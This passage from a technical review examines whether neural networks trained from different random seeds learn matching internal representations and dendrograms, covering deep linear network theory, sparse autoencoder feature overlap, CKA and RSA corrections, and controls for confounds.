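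Bali and colleagues conclude that the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, is more stable than the heads. This is plausible, but they measured the residual stream with CKA and the heads with cosine similarity, so a higher score for the residual stream does not necessarily mean greater agreement.

### Differences in what the copies predict

Copies differ in their predictions as well as in their hidden layers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares the probabilities that five copies of each of five Pythia models assigned to the next token. The copies became much more alike between training steps 16 and 256, while they were learning how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000, as they began to use context, even though every copy's predictions were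 still improving.

After that, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended up about as different as they had been at the start. Copies agreed more on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the", than on rare tokens and nouns. The largest model had 410 million parameters, far fewer than current commercial systems have. If the trend with size continues, results from small models may underestimate how similar copies of larger ones are, at least in their predictions.

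*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how separately trained copies of the smallest Pythia model handle ambiguous words. It suggests that the same ability may depend on different mechanisms in different copies, even when they saw the same tokens in the same order.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) resembles the original NETtalk comparison more closely. It drew two-dimensional maps of tokens for four small language models with different seeds, based on how the tokens affect each attention head. The large-scale structure of the maps was very similar, but the details differed for reasons the paper did not investigate. Like Sejnowski and Rosenberg's trees, the maps were compared mainly by eye.

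### Extracted features and a second source of randomness

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often look for features that combine many neurons. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to reconstruct a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Nandan and colleagues cite Michael Lan and others, who found significant alignment between such features in different language models.

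Comparing networks by their autoencoder features is difficult because each autoencoder also has its own seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of one language model, changing only the autoencoder's seed, and found that only 30% of the features recurred. If two separately trained language models also had 30% of their features in common, the autoencoders alone could account for the mismatch. A fair comparison would require training several autoencoders on each model and checking whether features recur less often between models than between autoencoders trained on the same model.

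The overlap depends on how many features the autoencoder has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that an average of 93% recurred with 15 features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), the figure fell from 92% with 512 features to 55% with 32,768. The overlap also depends on the matching rule. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) counted two features as a match only if they were each other's nearest neighbours and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and found that 1.1% to 3.9% recurred.

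Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that features that do not recur across autoencoders often come from small groups of directions that every autoencoder finds but divides up differently. Li and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion about units in separately trained image networks.

### Coarse structure recurs more reliably than fine structure

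The best evidence for this pattern comes from studies that apply one measure to the same networks at two levels of detail. Mehrer and colleagues' networks agreed more closely on category averages than on individual images, and Fehlauer and colleagues' models agreed more closely on common words than on rare ones. Comparisons that change both the measure and the level of detail, such as using CKA for the residual stream but best matches for attention heads, are harder to interpret.

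Each leaf in NETtalk's trees was an average over many examples, which made the trees more likely to match. If the leaves had been individual words, trees from the same three networks might have matched much less well.

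## Why separately trained networks can arrive at the same tree

The most complete explanation of why networks with different seeds agree on broad categories comes from deep linear networks, which have hidden layers but no nonlinear functions. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights could, but the distances between its hidden representations can still be measured, and its learning is simple enough to solve exactly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derived the solutions, and *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), by the same researchers, applied them to the learning of categories.

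### Splitting a task into modes

One of their examples has four items and seven features. (They also multiply the whole table by a constant, which doesn't affect the shape of the tree.)

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flies | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Swims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has bark | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
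| Has petals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each item has its own input unit, so all pairs of items are equally similar in the input. The network must learn to produce an item's column of features when that item's unit is on.

Singular value decomposition factors the table as USVᵀ, which splits it into modes. Each mode links a pattern over the items (a column of V) to a pattern over the features (a column of U), and its strength is its singular value s, an entry in the diagonal matrix S.

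| Mode | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose | Strength | Time to half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | √7 = 2.65 | 1.49 |
| Animals against plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | √3 = 1.73 | 2.15 |
| Canary against salmon | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.45 |
| Oak against rose | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 1 | 3.45 |

The times in the last column follow from the equations for learning. Let a be the strength with which the incoming weights carry a mode to the hidden layer, and b the strength with which the outgoing weights carry it to the output. If the modes do not interfere with one another, gradient descent in small steps gives

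τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ depends on the learning rate. Each strength grows in proportion to the other, so a mode that starts near zero grows slowly at first and then quickly, until ab reaches s. If a and b start equal and their product is u₀, the product reaches half its final value at

t = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

The table uses u₀ = 0.001 and measures time in units of τ. Stronger modes grow sooner, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates a canary from a salmon. Saxe and colleagues show that, for a while, the network increasingly predicts that salmon can fly. A network without a hidden layer learns all the modes at about the same time.

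The animal–plant division is clearest partway through training. When that mode reaches half strength, the squared hidden distance is about 0.93 between an animal and a plant and 0.14 between two items of the same kind. By the end of training, these distances are 2.73 and 2. A tree from a half-trained network could therefore show a clearer hierarchy than one from the finished network.

A network learns broad divisions first only if they have the strongest modes. Saxe and colleagues found that they do when features pass down an evolutionary tree with a small chance of changing on each branch. But they also constructed data in which an intermediate level, such as birds, has stronger modes than the broad categories above it. Other data have no hierarchy. If the items form a ring, with each one most like its neighbours, the network learns the ring, but any dendrogram must cut the ring somewhere,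 and the place may differ between seeds.

### Why the rotation cancels

Let W₁ be the table of incoming weights and W₂ the table of outgoing weights, so that an input x produces the hidden activations W₁x and the output W₂W₁x. When learning starts from small weights, it ends close to

W₁ = R√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S Rᵀ,

where √S contains the square roots of the strengths and R is a rotation or reflection that depends on the starting weights. Because RᵀR is the identity, W₂W₁ equals USVᵀ whatever R is, and every network gives the correct outputs.

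The same cancellation occurs in the hidden distances. The difference between the activation vectors of items i and j is R√S Vᵀ(xᵢ − xⱼ). Its squared length is

(xᵢ − xⱼ)ᵀ V√S RᵀR √S Vᵀ (xᵢ − xⱼ) = Σ s(vᵢ − vⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over the modes and vᵢ is item i's value in each mode. The seed affects only R, which has dropped out. Every such network therefore has the same distances and the same dendrogram, although its individual units may respond quite differently. The result doesn't depend on the width of the layer either, provided there are enough units for all the modes. In a wider layer R becomes a tall table, but RᵀR is still the identity.

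For two items of the same kind, only the mode that separates them contributes to the squared distance, which is 1 × (0.71 + 0.71)² = 2. For a canary and an oak, the animal–plant mode contributes √3 × 1² = 1.73 and the two weakest modes contribute 0.5 each, for a total of 2.73. All the common linkage rules join the two animals to each other, and the two plants to each other, at height √2, or 1.41. Single, complete and average linkage then join the two groups at √2.73, or 1.65.

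### Why small starting weights matter

The derivation assumes that the incoming and outgoing weights carry each mode equally strongly, so that a and b both end at √s. The learning equations show when this happens. Multiplying the first by a and the second by b gives both the same right-hand side, ab(s − ab), so a² and b² change at the same rate and their difference stays constant during training.

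Suppose the animal–plant mode starts with a = 0.5 and b = 2. Then a² − b² is −3.75 and stays constant during training. Training ends when ab = √3, which requires a² = 0.68 and b² = 4.43. The mode then contributes 0.68 to the squared distance between an animal and a plant, instead of the 1.73 it would contribute if it were balanced. If the other modes are balanced, the total is 1.68, which is less than the 2 between two animals, so the tree no longer separates animals from plants. If both starting strengths are a hundred times smaller, the mode contributes 1.73 to two decimal places.

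Saxe and colleagues tested this by training networks with 32 hidden units on the four items. Two networks that started from very small weights had different unit responses but nearly identical tables of inner products between items. Two that started from weights 5,000 times larger learned the same outputs, but their tables differed.

A leftover imbalance has the largest proportional effect on weak modes. If a² − b² is −0.5, a mode of strength 1.73 contributes 1.5 to the squared distances, a loss of 13%, while a mode of strength 0.1 contributes only 0.02, a loss of 81%. This may be one reason why real networks trained from different seeds represent broad categories more consistently than individual stimuli, although nobody has shown that the linear calculation explains those results.

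It is also unclear whether NETtalk's starting weights were small in the relevant sense. Each lay between −0.3 and 0.3, but the squares of the 80 weights leaving one input unit would have summed to about 2.4, which is similar to the final strengths of the modes in the four-item example. The comparison is rough because NETtalk's units were nonlinear, but the agreement among its trees may not have come from small starting weights.

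### The same outputs with a different tree

Any invertible table G can replace R, provided that its inverse appears in the outgoing weights:

W₁ = G√S Vᵀ and W₂ = U√S G⁻¹.

The product is still USVᵀ, so every output is unchanged. But the squared distances now contain GᵀG instead of RᵀR. Unless GᵀG is a multiple of the identity, the ratios between the distances can change, and so can the tree.

If G shrinks the animal–plant direction of the hidden layer to √0.1, or 32%, of its length, and G⁻¹ stretches it back on the way to the output, the mode's contribution falls from 1.73 to 0.17.

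| Squared distances | Same kind | Different kinds | Complete-linkage tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 2 | 2 | No meaningful groups |
| Hidden layer with R | 2 | 2.73 | Animals, plants |
| Hidden layer with G | 2 | 1.17 | Each pair has one animal and one plant |
| Outputs | 2 | 4 | Animals, plants |

With G, the four distances between an animal and a plant are tied, so the program's tie-breaking rule determines which animal joins which plant. A researcher would not notice the change from the outputs.

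The table also shows where the hierarchy comes from. The inputs weight every mode equally, the hidden layer with R weights each mode by s, and the outputs weight each by s². The hidden layer's structure therefore falls between that of the inputs and that of the targets. Equivalently, Saxe and colleagues show that the table of inner products between outputs is the square of the table for hidden patterns.

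The solutions with R are the ones with the smallest weights. For a single mode, a² + b² equals 2ab + (a − b)². Since ab must equal s, the sum is smallest when a and b are equal. Saxe and colleagues prove the general result for whole tables of weights. In the example, the squared weights sum to 12.8 with R and 26.8 with G.

But much less than this is enough to change the tree. The division into animals and plants disappears once the animal–plant mode contributes less than 1. This requires shrinking its direction by about 24%, which raises the total by only 4%. A network can therefore have close to the smallest possible weights and still have the wrong tree, at least when the distances between groups are only slightly larger than those within them.

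### What noise and weight penalties select

In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every set of weights that solves a task in a linear network with one hidden layer, without assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated. They found that the hidden patterns can be almost arbitrary. In one solution to a task about a hierarchy of items, the patterns form the outline of an elephant.

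They then asked which practical requirements for a network would rule out such solutions. In the table, X contains the training inputs and ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared entries of W.

| Demand on the network | Quantity it keeps small | Does it fix the hidden distances? |
|---|---|---|
| Low error on new data | Error of the overall function | No |
| Resistance to noise in the inputs | ‖W₂W₁‖² | No |
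| Resistance to noise in the weights | ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |
| Small weights | ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖² | Yes |

Noise in the inputs passes through both layers, so its effect depends only on the product W₂W₁, which G does not change. When the noise is in the weights, the hidden activations multiply any error in the outgoing weights, and the outgoing weights multiply any error in the hidden activations. Making the activations smaller makes the outgoing weights larger, and the balance that minimizes the effect of the noise determines the distances.

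Good performance on new data is therefore not evidence that a network has the distances its task would suggest. Each of the last two demands does lead to a single set of distances, but the two sets differ unless the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable. Networks trained with noisy weights could all share one tree, and those trained with a penalty on large weights could share another, even if every network computed the same function.

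Braun and colleagues also moved networks at random among the solutions to a task and tracked their RSA scores. The scores stayed constant when both networks satisfied a constraint that fixes the distances. When a network could take any solution that minimizes ‖W₂W₁‖², the size of its overall function, its scores fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the other network computed the same function.

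These results fit two findings from larger networks. Weight decay made the attention heads in Bali and colleagues' language models more stable across seeds, and dropout made Mehrer and colleagues' image networks more consistent. Switching off a unit has the same effect as briefly setting its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout is similar to the noise that Braun and colleagues analyse, though not quite the same.

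### A rival explanation from the noise in training

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, argue that ordinary training already contains the noise needed to select one arrangement. Each training step uses a small random batch of examples and has a finite size. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as adding a penalty of

(η/4) × the average of ‖g‖²

to the error, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient (the direction and size of the correction) computed from a batch. Replacing R with G doesn't alter the error, but it does alter the gradients, so training drifts towards the solutions where they fluctuate least.

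For deep linear networks, they prove that the solutions with the smallest penalty have the same hidden patterns up to rotation and overall scale, even if the networks' inputs have gone through different invertible linear transformations. With weight decay alone, the patterns depend on the transformation. Both explanations therefore predict matching trees for networks that differ only in their seed, but their predictions differ for networks with different input codes. The theorem doesn't cover Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks, because their input codes were not invertible linear transformations of one another, so the fairly good agreement between those networks in the first experiment doesn't clearly favour the explanation from training noise.

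The theorem also predicts that all hidden layers match one another. Ziyin and colleagues found this in six-layer networks trained on randomly transformed images of digits, both with linear units and with tanh, a smooth nonlinear function. In two large vision transformers, the layers were similar but did not match perfectly. The prediction fails for many image networks. Kornblith and colleagues could almost always distinguish their networks' layers using linear CKA, which would be impossible if all the layers had the same geometry. Noise from training may still push networks towards a common arrangement, but in these networks it has not eliminated the differences between layers.

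### How much carries over to nonlinear networks

The result that one function permits different trees holds fully for ReLU networks. The doubled ReLU unit was a small example, and Braun and colleagues gave a larger one using a network with 1,024 hidden ReLU units that classified handwritten digits. They changed its hidden activations for 1,024 images until the activations together formed a picture of two elephants, without changing the predicted class of any training image. Much as Theiss and colleagues did, they also rescaled units, duplicated units and added units with no outgoing weights, all of which preserved the outputs exactly.

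In networks trained from eight random starts, these three changes did not affect robustness to noisy inputs but reduced robustness to noisy weights, as in the linear theory. Duplication did less harm than the other two changes because the noise in the two copies partly averaged out. The experiment shows that nonlinear networks can gain something from a compact hidden layer, but not that the gain is large enough to give every seed the same tree.

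The evidence that networks learn strong modes first is good but limited to a few tasks. Saxe and colleagues trained a tanh network on 32 items whose 1,000 features came from a five-level tree. It learned the modes in the predicted order and at roughly the predicted times, with some delay. They warn that the close match probably depends on the problem. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) instead calculates how ReLU networks learn from modules built out of linear networks.

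Van Rossem and Saxe (2024), in *When Representations Align*, drop the assumption of linearity. They treat the steps from input to hidden layer and from hidden layer to output as arbitrary smooth functions, assuming the network is flexible enough that its design does not matter. The resulting theory describes some aspects of learning in networks with various designs and activation functions, although many details still depend on the design.

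The claim that matters most for comparing dendrograms is that small starting weights lead every seed to the same distances. This has been proved only for linear networks. Theiss and colleagues' result for nonlinear networks applies to those with the smallest weights, which training may not reach.

### How categories form across the layers of an image network

The linear theory describes how categories separate over time. In a deep image network, categories separate in a similar way from layer to layer, as in the earlier example of animals and artefacts. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues examined a 152-layer ResNet in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks* (2020), using 90,000 photographs from 300 ImageNet classes. At each layer they looked for density peaks, which are regions of activation space where many images lie close together.

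| Layer | Main density peaks |
|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 to 142 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 145 to 148 | Many, for groups of similar classes and some single classes |
| 152 onwards | About one per class |

The network discards a grouping that is useless for the task, then builds a useful one, starting with the broadest division. Grouping by single class emerges abruptly just after layer 142, where the share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to its own class rises from 10% to 72% within about ten layers. Doimo and colleagues compare this change to nucleation, the formation of the first crystals in a cooling liquid.

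The early division is rough. At layer 142, the adjusted Rand index between the peaks and the true split into animals and artefacts was only 0.22. If the two peaks are about equal in size, roughly a quarter of the images are in the wrong peak.

The final layer keeps traces of the hierarchy. Doimo and colleagues drew a dendrogram of the layer's animal peaks, first joining the peaks with the densest region between them. The top division separates mammals from other animals, and lower branches group birds, reptiles and similar breeds of dog. The targets can't have supplied these groups, because each class has its own output unit and all classes are equally different from one another. The likely source is the photographs, much as the statistics linking letters and phonemes were the source in Rosenberg's network. The four-item example, by contrast, had structured targets and unstructured inputs.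 The linear theory can describe both cases through the correlations between inputs and outputs, but its exact solutions assume uncorrelated inputs, and the pixels of photographs are strongly correlated.

The parallel with the theory is therefore suggestive but doesn't test it. The order of layers in a finished network is not the order in which it learned the categories, and the density peaks come from a single pretrained copy, so they can't show whether another seed would produce the same hierarchy. Doimo and colleagues found that same-class neighbours also rose late and sharply in image networks of other designs trained on ImageNet, but more gradually when they trained the 152-layer network on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 has only ten categories and therefore little hierarchy to learn, so the seed comparisons that used it are a poor test of whether separately trained networks build a deep hierarchy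 in the same way.

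## What an agreement establishes and which controls it needs

Two matching trees could result from coincidence, a shared algorithm, or something in between. The table lists the conclusions a researcher might draw, from weakest to strongest, with a control for each.

| Conclusion | Control |
|---|---|
| The match exceeds chance | Shuffle one network's stimulus labels and score again |
| It exceeds what the inputs already show | Build the same tree from the raw inputs |
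| It exceeds what the training labels force | Shuffle only within categories, or compare category averages |
| It comes from training | Compare untrained networks |
| It is specific to the task | Compare networks trained on another task |
| It holds for other stimuli | Use new stimuli in which correlated features come apart |
| The networks use the structure | Change the activations and record the outputs |
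| The networks run the same algorithm | Compare behaviour and interventions across many conditions |

The order is approximate. A match can hold for new stimuli and still come entirely from the inputs, so a match that passes a later control still needs the earlier ones.

### Correcting a score for chance

As the earlier example with 79 stimuli showed, CKA can be well above zero for unrelated networks. If two layers each have d independent, equally variable units and receive n stimuli, CKA averages about d/(n + d). This is 0.17 with five stimuli per unit and 0.89 with eight units per stimulus. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) reports that standard CKA can reach its maximum on random data. Shuffling the stimuli in real brain recordings also had little effect on the score, whereas a debiased version detected only genuine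 agreement.

The distance correlation score and the cophenetic correlation avoid this bias because both average zero over all ways of shuffling the labels. But any score rises if the researcher compares many pairs of layers and reports only the best one. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* turns the permutation test into a correction for both problems. It shuffles the stimuli many times, finds the threshold that chance exceeds only 5% of the time, and rescales the score:

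calibrated score = (observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold).

Scores below the threshold become zero. If the threshold is 0.5, an observed CKA of 0.6 becomes 0.2. When the reported score is the best over many layer pairs, each shuffle applies to every layer at once, and the threshold is calculated from the best score in each shuffle.

This correction changed a prominent conclusion. Huh and colleagues had proposed in 2024 that networks converge on a shared representation as they become more capable, even when some process images and others text. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* tested 204 pairs of an image network and a language network on 1,024 captioned pictures. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language network's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and lowered the correlation for Procrustes distance from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation stayed near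 0.85 for a score that counts how many of each stimulus's ten nearest neighbours the two networks share. The paper concludes that more capable networks increasingly agree on which stimuli are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. The neighbour score is local and compares only which stimuli are neighbours, whereas CKA covers all the stimuli and depends on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduces a score that covers all the stimuli without comparing numerical distances. It takes each network's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every stimulus, and divides the number of links the two trees share by n − 1, the number of links in each tree.

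Single linkage merges groups along exactly these links, so the result is directly relevant to dendrograms. All 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and larger networks generally shared more. This suggests that the agreement extends beyond small neighbourhoods to the links that connect the whole set.

Two networks can share every link and still have different dendrograms. For example, networks with activations 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 0, 1.1, 2.1, 3.3 have the same three links, but single linkage joins w and x first in the first network and x and y first in the second. Counting links therefore avoids some of the instability that near ties cause in trees.

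You and colleagues then required the shared links to have similar lengths as well. They scaled each network's distances to a common size and multiplied each shared link by

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks and a smaller τ makes the test stricter. The average score fell to 83% of its original value with τ = 1, 35% with τ = 0.1 and 5.5% with τ = 0.01.

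The formula penalizes even small differences in length heavily, which makes these falls look dramatic. A 10% difference alone would reduce a link's weight to 91%, 39% and almost zero as the test becomes stricter. The reported values suggest that shared links typically differed by roughly 10% to 20%, which is fairly modest. The advantage of larger networks shrank as the test became stricter, which is better evidence that distances do not converge.

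Both corrections matter most when networks differ in width or depth. Networks that differ only in their seed have roughly the same chance level, so the bias raises all their scores without changing their order much.

### Removing what the inputs and labels supply

Two networks may agree because both preserve the similarities among their inputs. A tree built from the raw inputs, with the same distance and linkage, gives a baseline. With distances, one can also calculate how much agreement remains after removing the inputs' contribution. If the two networks' distances correlate at r₁₂ with each other and at r₁ and r₂ with the input distances, the remaining correlation is

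(r₁₂ − r₁r₂) / √[(1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)].

If two networks correlate at 0.6 with each other and each correlates at 0.7 with the inputs, their partial correlation controlling for the inputs is only 0.22. For Laakso and Cottrell's colour networks with the real encoding, the average correlations of 0.934 between networks and 0.232 with the inputs give a much higher partial correlation of about 0.93. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* cites a similar, regression-based correction that Cui and colleagues proposed for RSA and CKA in 2022.

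This calculation removes only what the raw distances capture. Shifting a photograph of a fence sideways by a few pixels may change its pixel values a lot, but most convolutional networks will respond to it in much the same way. Two networks could share this tolerance because of their design, and it would look learned.

Training labels also contribute to agreement between networks, as Townsend's category averages showed. Shuffling stimuli only within their categories includes that contribution in the chance level. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* likewise notes that its guarantees fail for grouped stimuli unless the shuffles preserve the groups.

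The breadth of the labels can also affect whether a tree has a visible hierarchy. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, compared two copies of InceptionV3, an image network. One had learned ImageNet's 1,000 narrow labels, such as "Dalmatian", and the other had learned 308 broader labels for the same classes, such as "dog". They built a dendrogram for each copy from the 2,048 activations in its last hidden layer.

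The network with broad labels produced a clear hierarchy, with main branches for dogs, other natural things and artificial things, but the network with narrow labels did not. Peterson and colleagues attribute the separate branch for dogs to the fact that dogs make up over 10% of ImageNet. No label in either set meant "natural" or "artificial", so that division did not come directly from the labels.

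The evidence that broad labels caused the difference is limited. Peterson and colleagues used one network per label set and judged the trees by eye. They also downloaded a pretrained narrow-label network but trained the broad-label one from scratch, so the labels may not have been the only difference. Doimo and colleagues found groups such as mammals and birds in the final layer of another network trained on narrow labels, though they used density peaks instead of clustering individual images. A network trained on narrow labels may therefore contain a hierarchy that an ordinary dendrogram doesn't show.

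Peterson and colleagues also compared the networks with people's ratings of how similar 120 images were. The broad-label network explained 57% of the variance in the ratings, and the narrow-label network explained 38%. A third network, trained on the broad labels and then tuned on the narrow ones, had a tree that resembled the broad-label network's but explained only 41%. Two networks can therefore have similar-looking trees but differ considerably in how well their similarities match an outside standard.

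### Separating training from design, and one task from another

Untrained networks show how much agreement the inputs and the network's design produce together, but comparing their agreement with that of trained networks isn't enough to show what training contributed. Suppose the distances in two untrained copies correlate at 0.9 and those in the trained copies at 0.7. If the trained distances correlate at only 0.2 with the untrained ones, training has replaced one shared arrangement with another, even though agreement fell. The formula above then gives a correlation of 0.69 between the trained copies after removing the untrained distances. Agreement can realistically fall during training, since Mehrer and colleagues' copies became less alike as they learned.

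Untrained networks also need the same treatment as trained ones. If a researcher reweights only the trained network's units to improve its match, some of its advantage over the untrained network may come from the reweighting. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, which compares nine image networks with human brain activity, therefore evaluates the contributions of training and reweighting separately.

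A match that comes from training may still not be specific to the task. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) used RSA to compare networks trained on easy features, which are linear functions of the input, or hard ones, which are highly nonlinear. They compared five networks for each combination of tasks. In some cases, networks trained only on hard tasks resembled one another less than they resembled networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. A researcher who relied on the scores alone in those cases would have grouped together networks trained on different tasks.

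Results from another of their networks suggest why. The network learned one easy and one hard feature and classified new inputs perfectly on both. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in its last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%, although the output depended equally on both.

Such an imbalance can make a similarity score almost insensitive to the hard feature. Suppose a network has 50% of its variance along the easy direction and 5% along the hard one, with the rest spread too thinly to affect CKA. Its CKA with a network that has the same easy direction but lacks the hard one is 0.995.

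A dendrogram could miss the hard feature too. Suppose the total variance is 1 and each feature is present in half the stimuli. A difference in the easy feature then adds 2 to the squared distance between two stimuli, while a difference in the hard feature adds 0.2. Spreading the remaining variance evenly over 20 directions would make the squared distances vary by about 0.28, which is enough to hide the hard feature. The top of the tree would separate stimuli by the easy feature, and the lower branches would mostly reflect noise.

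Lampinen and colleagues found two main causes of the imbalance. Networks tend to give more variance to features they learn first, and training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Hard features can also have several representations that are not linear transformations of one another. For example, a network can compute XOR by drawing its boundaries in different places, so two networks trained from different seeds may solve the same problem but have different distances between their representations of the inputs. The original experiments, in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), showed that a feature's frequency and position in the input also matter.

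### Confounded stimuli

Different systems can produce matching distances when features vary together, like colour and shape in the earlier example of red circles and green squares. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this a mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. In their simplest example, one system represents similarity by Euclidean distance and the other by angle.

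| Centres of the two clusters | Distance between centres | Cosine of the angle | Correlation between systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 | High |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 | Low |

With the first set of stimuli, both systems separate the clusters. With the second, the clusters lie in the same direction from the origin, so only the system that uses Euclidean distance separates them. Changing only the stimuli therefore changes the score between the two systems.

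Dujmović and colleagues then tested image networks on photographs in ten categories. They marked each training image with one pixel whose position identified the image's category. Networks trained on these images classified marked images perfectly but were close to chance on unmarked ones, so they relied on the pixel alone. A normally trained network ignored the pixel.

In one version, the distances between pixel positions mirrored the normal network's distances between categories. On marked images, the RSA score between the pixel network and the normal one was about as high as between two normal networks, but on unmarked images it was low. The score was also much lower for networks whose pixel positions did not mirror these distances, even though they relied on a pixel too.

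Dujmović and colleagues set up this experiment to produce a high score. They chose the pixel positions and computed the scores from only the five most typical images in each category, which gives the distances between categories more influence. In a later experiment that needed less arrangement, they placed the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy, with all animate categories near one another and faces closer to other faces than to bodies. Networks that relied on these pixels matched human brain responses as well as a network trained on natural images did. The match was significantly worse when the pixels were placed randomly.

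That result is a particular concern for dendrograms because they display hierarchies. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, texture and probably colour. Three networks that each relied on a different one of these features could all produce dendrograms with the same top division.

Networks that differ only in their seed are less prone to this problem than the networks in these experiments, which were trained on different images. Training on the same images makes networks more likely to learn the same features. But when two features predict the label equally well, which one each network relies on could still depend on its seed.

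Resampling the stimuli can answer part of the criticism of RSA, but it can't remove a confound present throughout the collection. If every ship in the collection is on water, every ship in every resample will be too. Dujmović and colleagues know of no statistical method that fully removes such confounds from complex images.

Stimulus design is a better remedy. Researchers can put ships on grass and cars on water, or choose images on which two networks' predictions differ. They can also compare a network's distance matrix with one derived from a specific hypothesis, such as the hypothesis that only brightness matters. Dujmović and colleagues consider this a sound use of RSA. These methods work only for features that someone has thought to test, and a natural photograph has too many features to test them all.

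The critics show experimentally that confounds can produce high scores, but they acknowledge that they can't tell whether confounds explain the matches in published studies.

Churchland held that relations among patterns give them their meaning. On that view, a pixel network and a normal one represent the categories alike when the distances between their patterns match, which means that the same two networks represent the categories alike only when the images are marked.

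### Whether the networks use the structure

A division in a dendrogram may have no effect on what the network does. For example, a hidden unit with no outgoing weights can split the stimuli into two groups without influencing any output. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their network has two yes-or-no outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour.

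Changing a network's activations and recording the effect can show whether the network uses a division. In the linear network that learned about a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, the animals and plants are 1.32 apart along one direction of the hidden layer. Moving the canary's activation vector by that distance towards the plants changes the output for "moves" from 1 to 0 and the output for "has roots" from 0 to 1, so the network uses this direction. A useful control is to move the vector equally far in a random direction, which would have little effect in a wide layer.

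To compare two networks, the researcher would apply the same procedure to the same division in each. If both networks' answers change in the same way, the shared branch reflects something that both networks use.

Decoding is easier but gives weaker evidence, because a decoder can find information that the network never uses. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) trains a decoder to classify images from each system's activations, then correlates the two decoders' decisions image by image. This comparison ignores variation irrelevant to the task.

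Researchers usually choose where to intervene by looking for the directions with the most variance, so they may never test a hard feature that accounts for only 5% of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues add that a strong intervention can overwhelm the effects of other features, making the tested feature look like the only cause. A successful intervention therefore shows that the network uses a division, but not that the tree includes every division it uses.

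Some philosophers also think use is necessary for representation. In *Meaning from matching*, Mamak and Miłkowski (2025) defend the view that a neural arrangement can represent the world by sharing its structure. On their account, the system must also use the arrangement to guide its readiness for action and be able to detect errors in it, for example by checking whether different sources agree. They accept that RSA alone cannot fully describe such a mechanism. Their account therefore supports treating matching distances as evidence about representation, but not as sufficient evidence.

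### Whether the networks run the same algorithm

Finding that two networks use the same intermediate result does not show that they compute it the same way. For example, both could use the division between animals and plants, but one could compute it from outlines and the other from texture.

Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the gap between computation and representation with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing with encrypted data. Each step produces an encrypted result that, once decrypted, equals the result of the same step in the ordinary computation. The encrypted and unencrypted versions of a program go through the same steps, but the distances among their internal states may be unrelated. Encrypted computation is generally too slow for many practical uses, and they suggest that such practical limits may lead real networks to use simpler representations that are more alike.

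They recommend studying a system's behaviour as completely as possible, under many conditions, and testing how its representations contribute to each part of that behaviour. This is feasible for a small network with two outputs. For a large image or language network, a claim about a shared algorithm will usually have to cover only a specific part of the behaviour.

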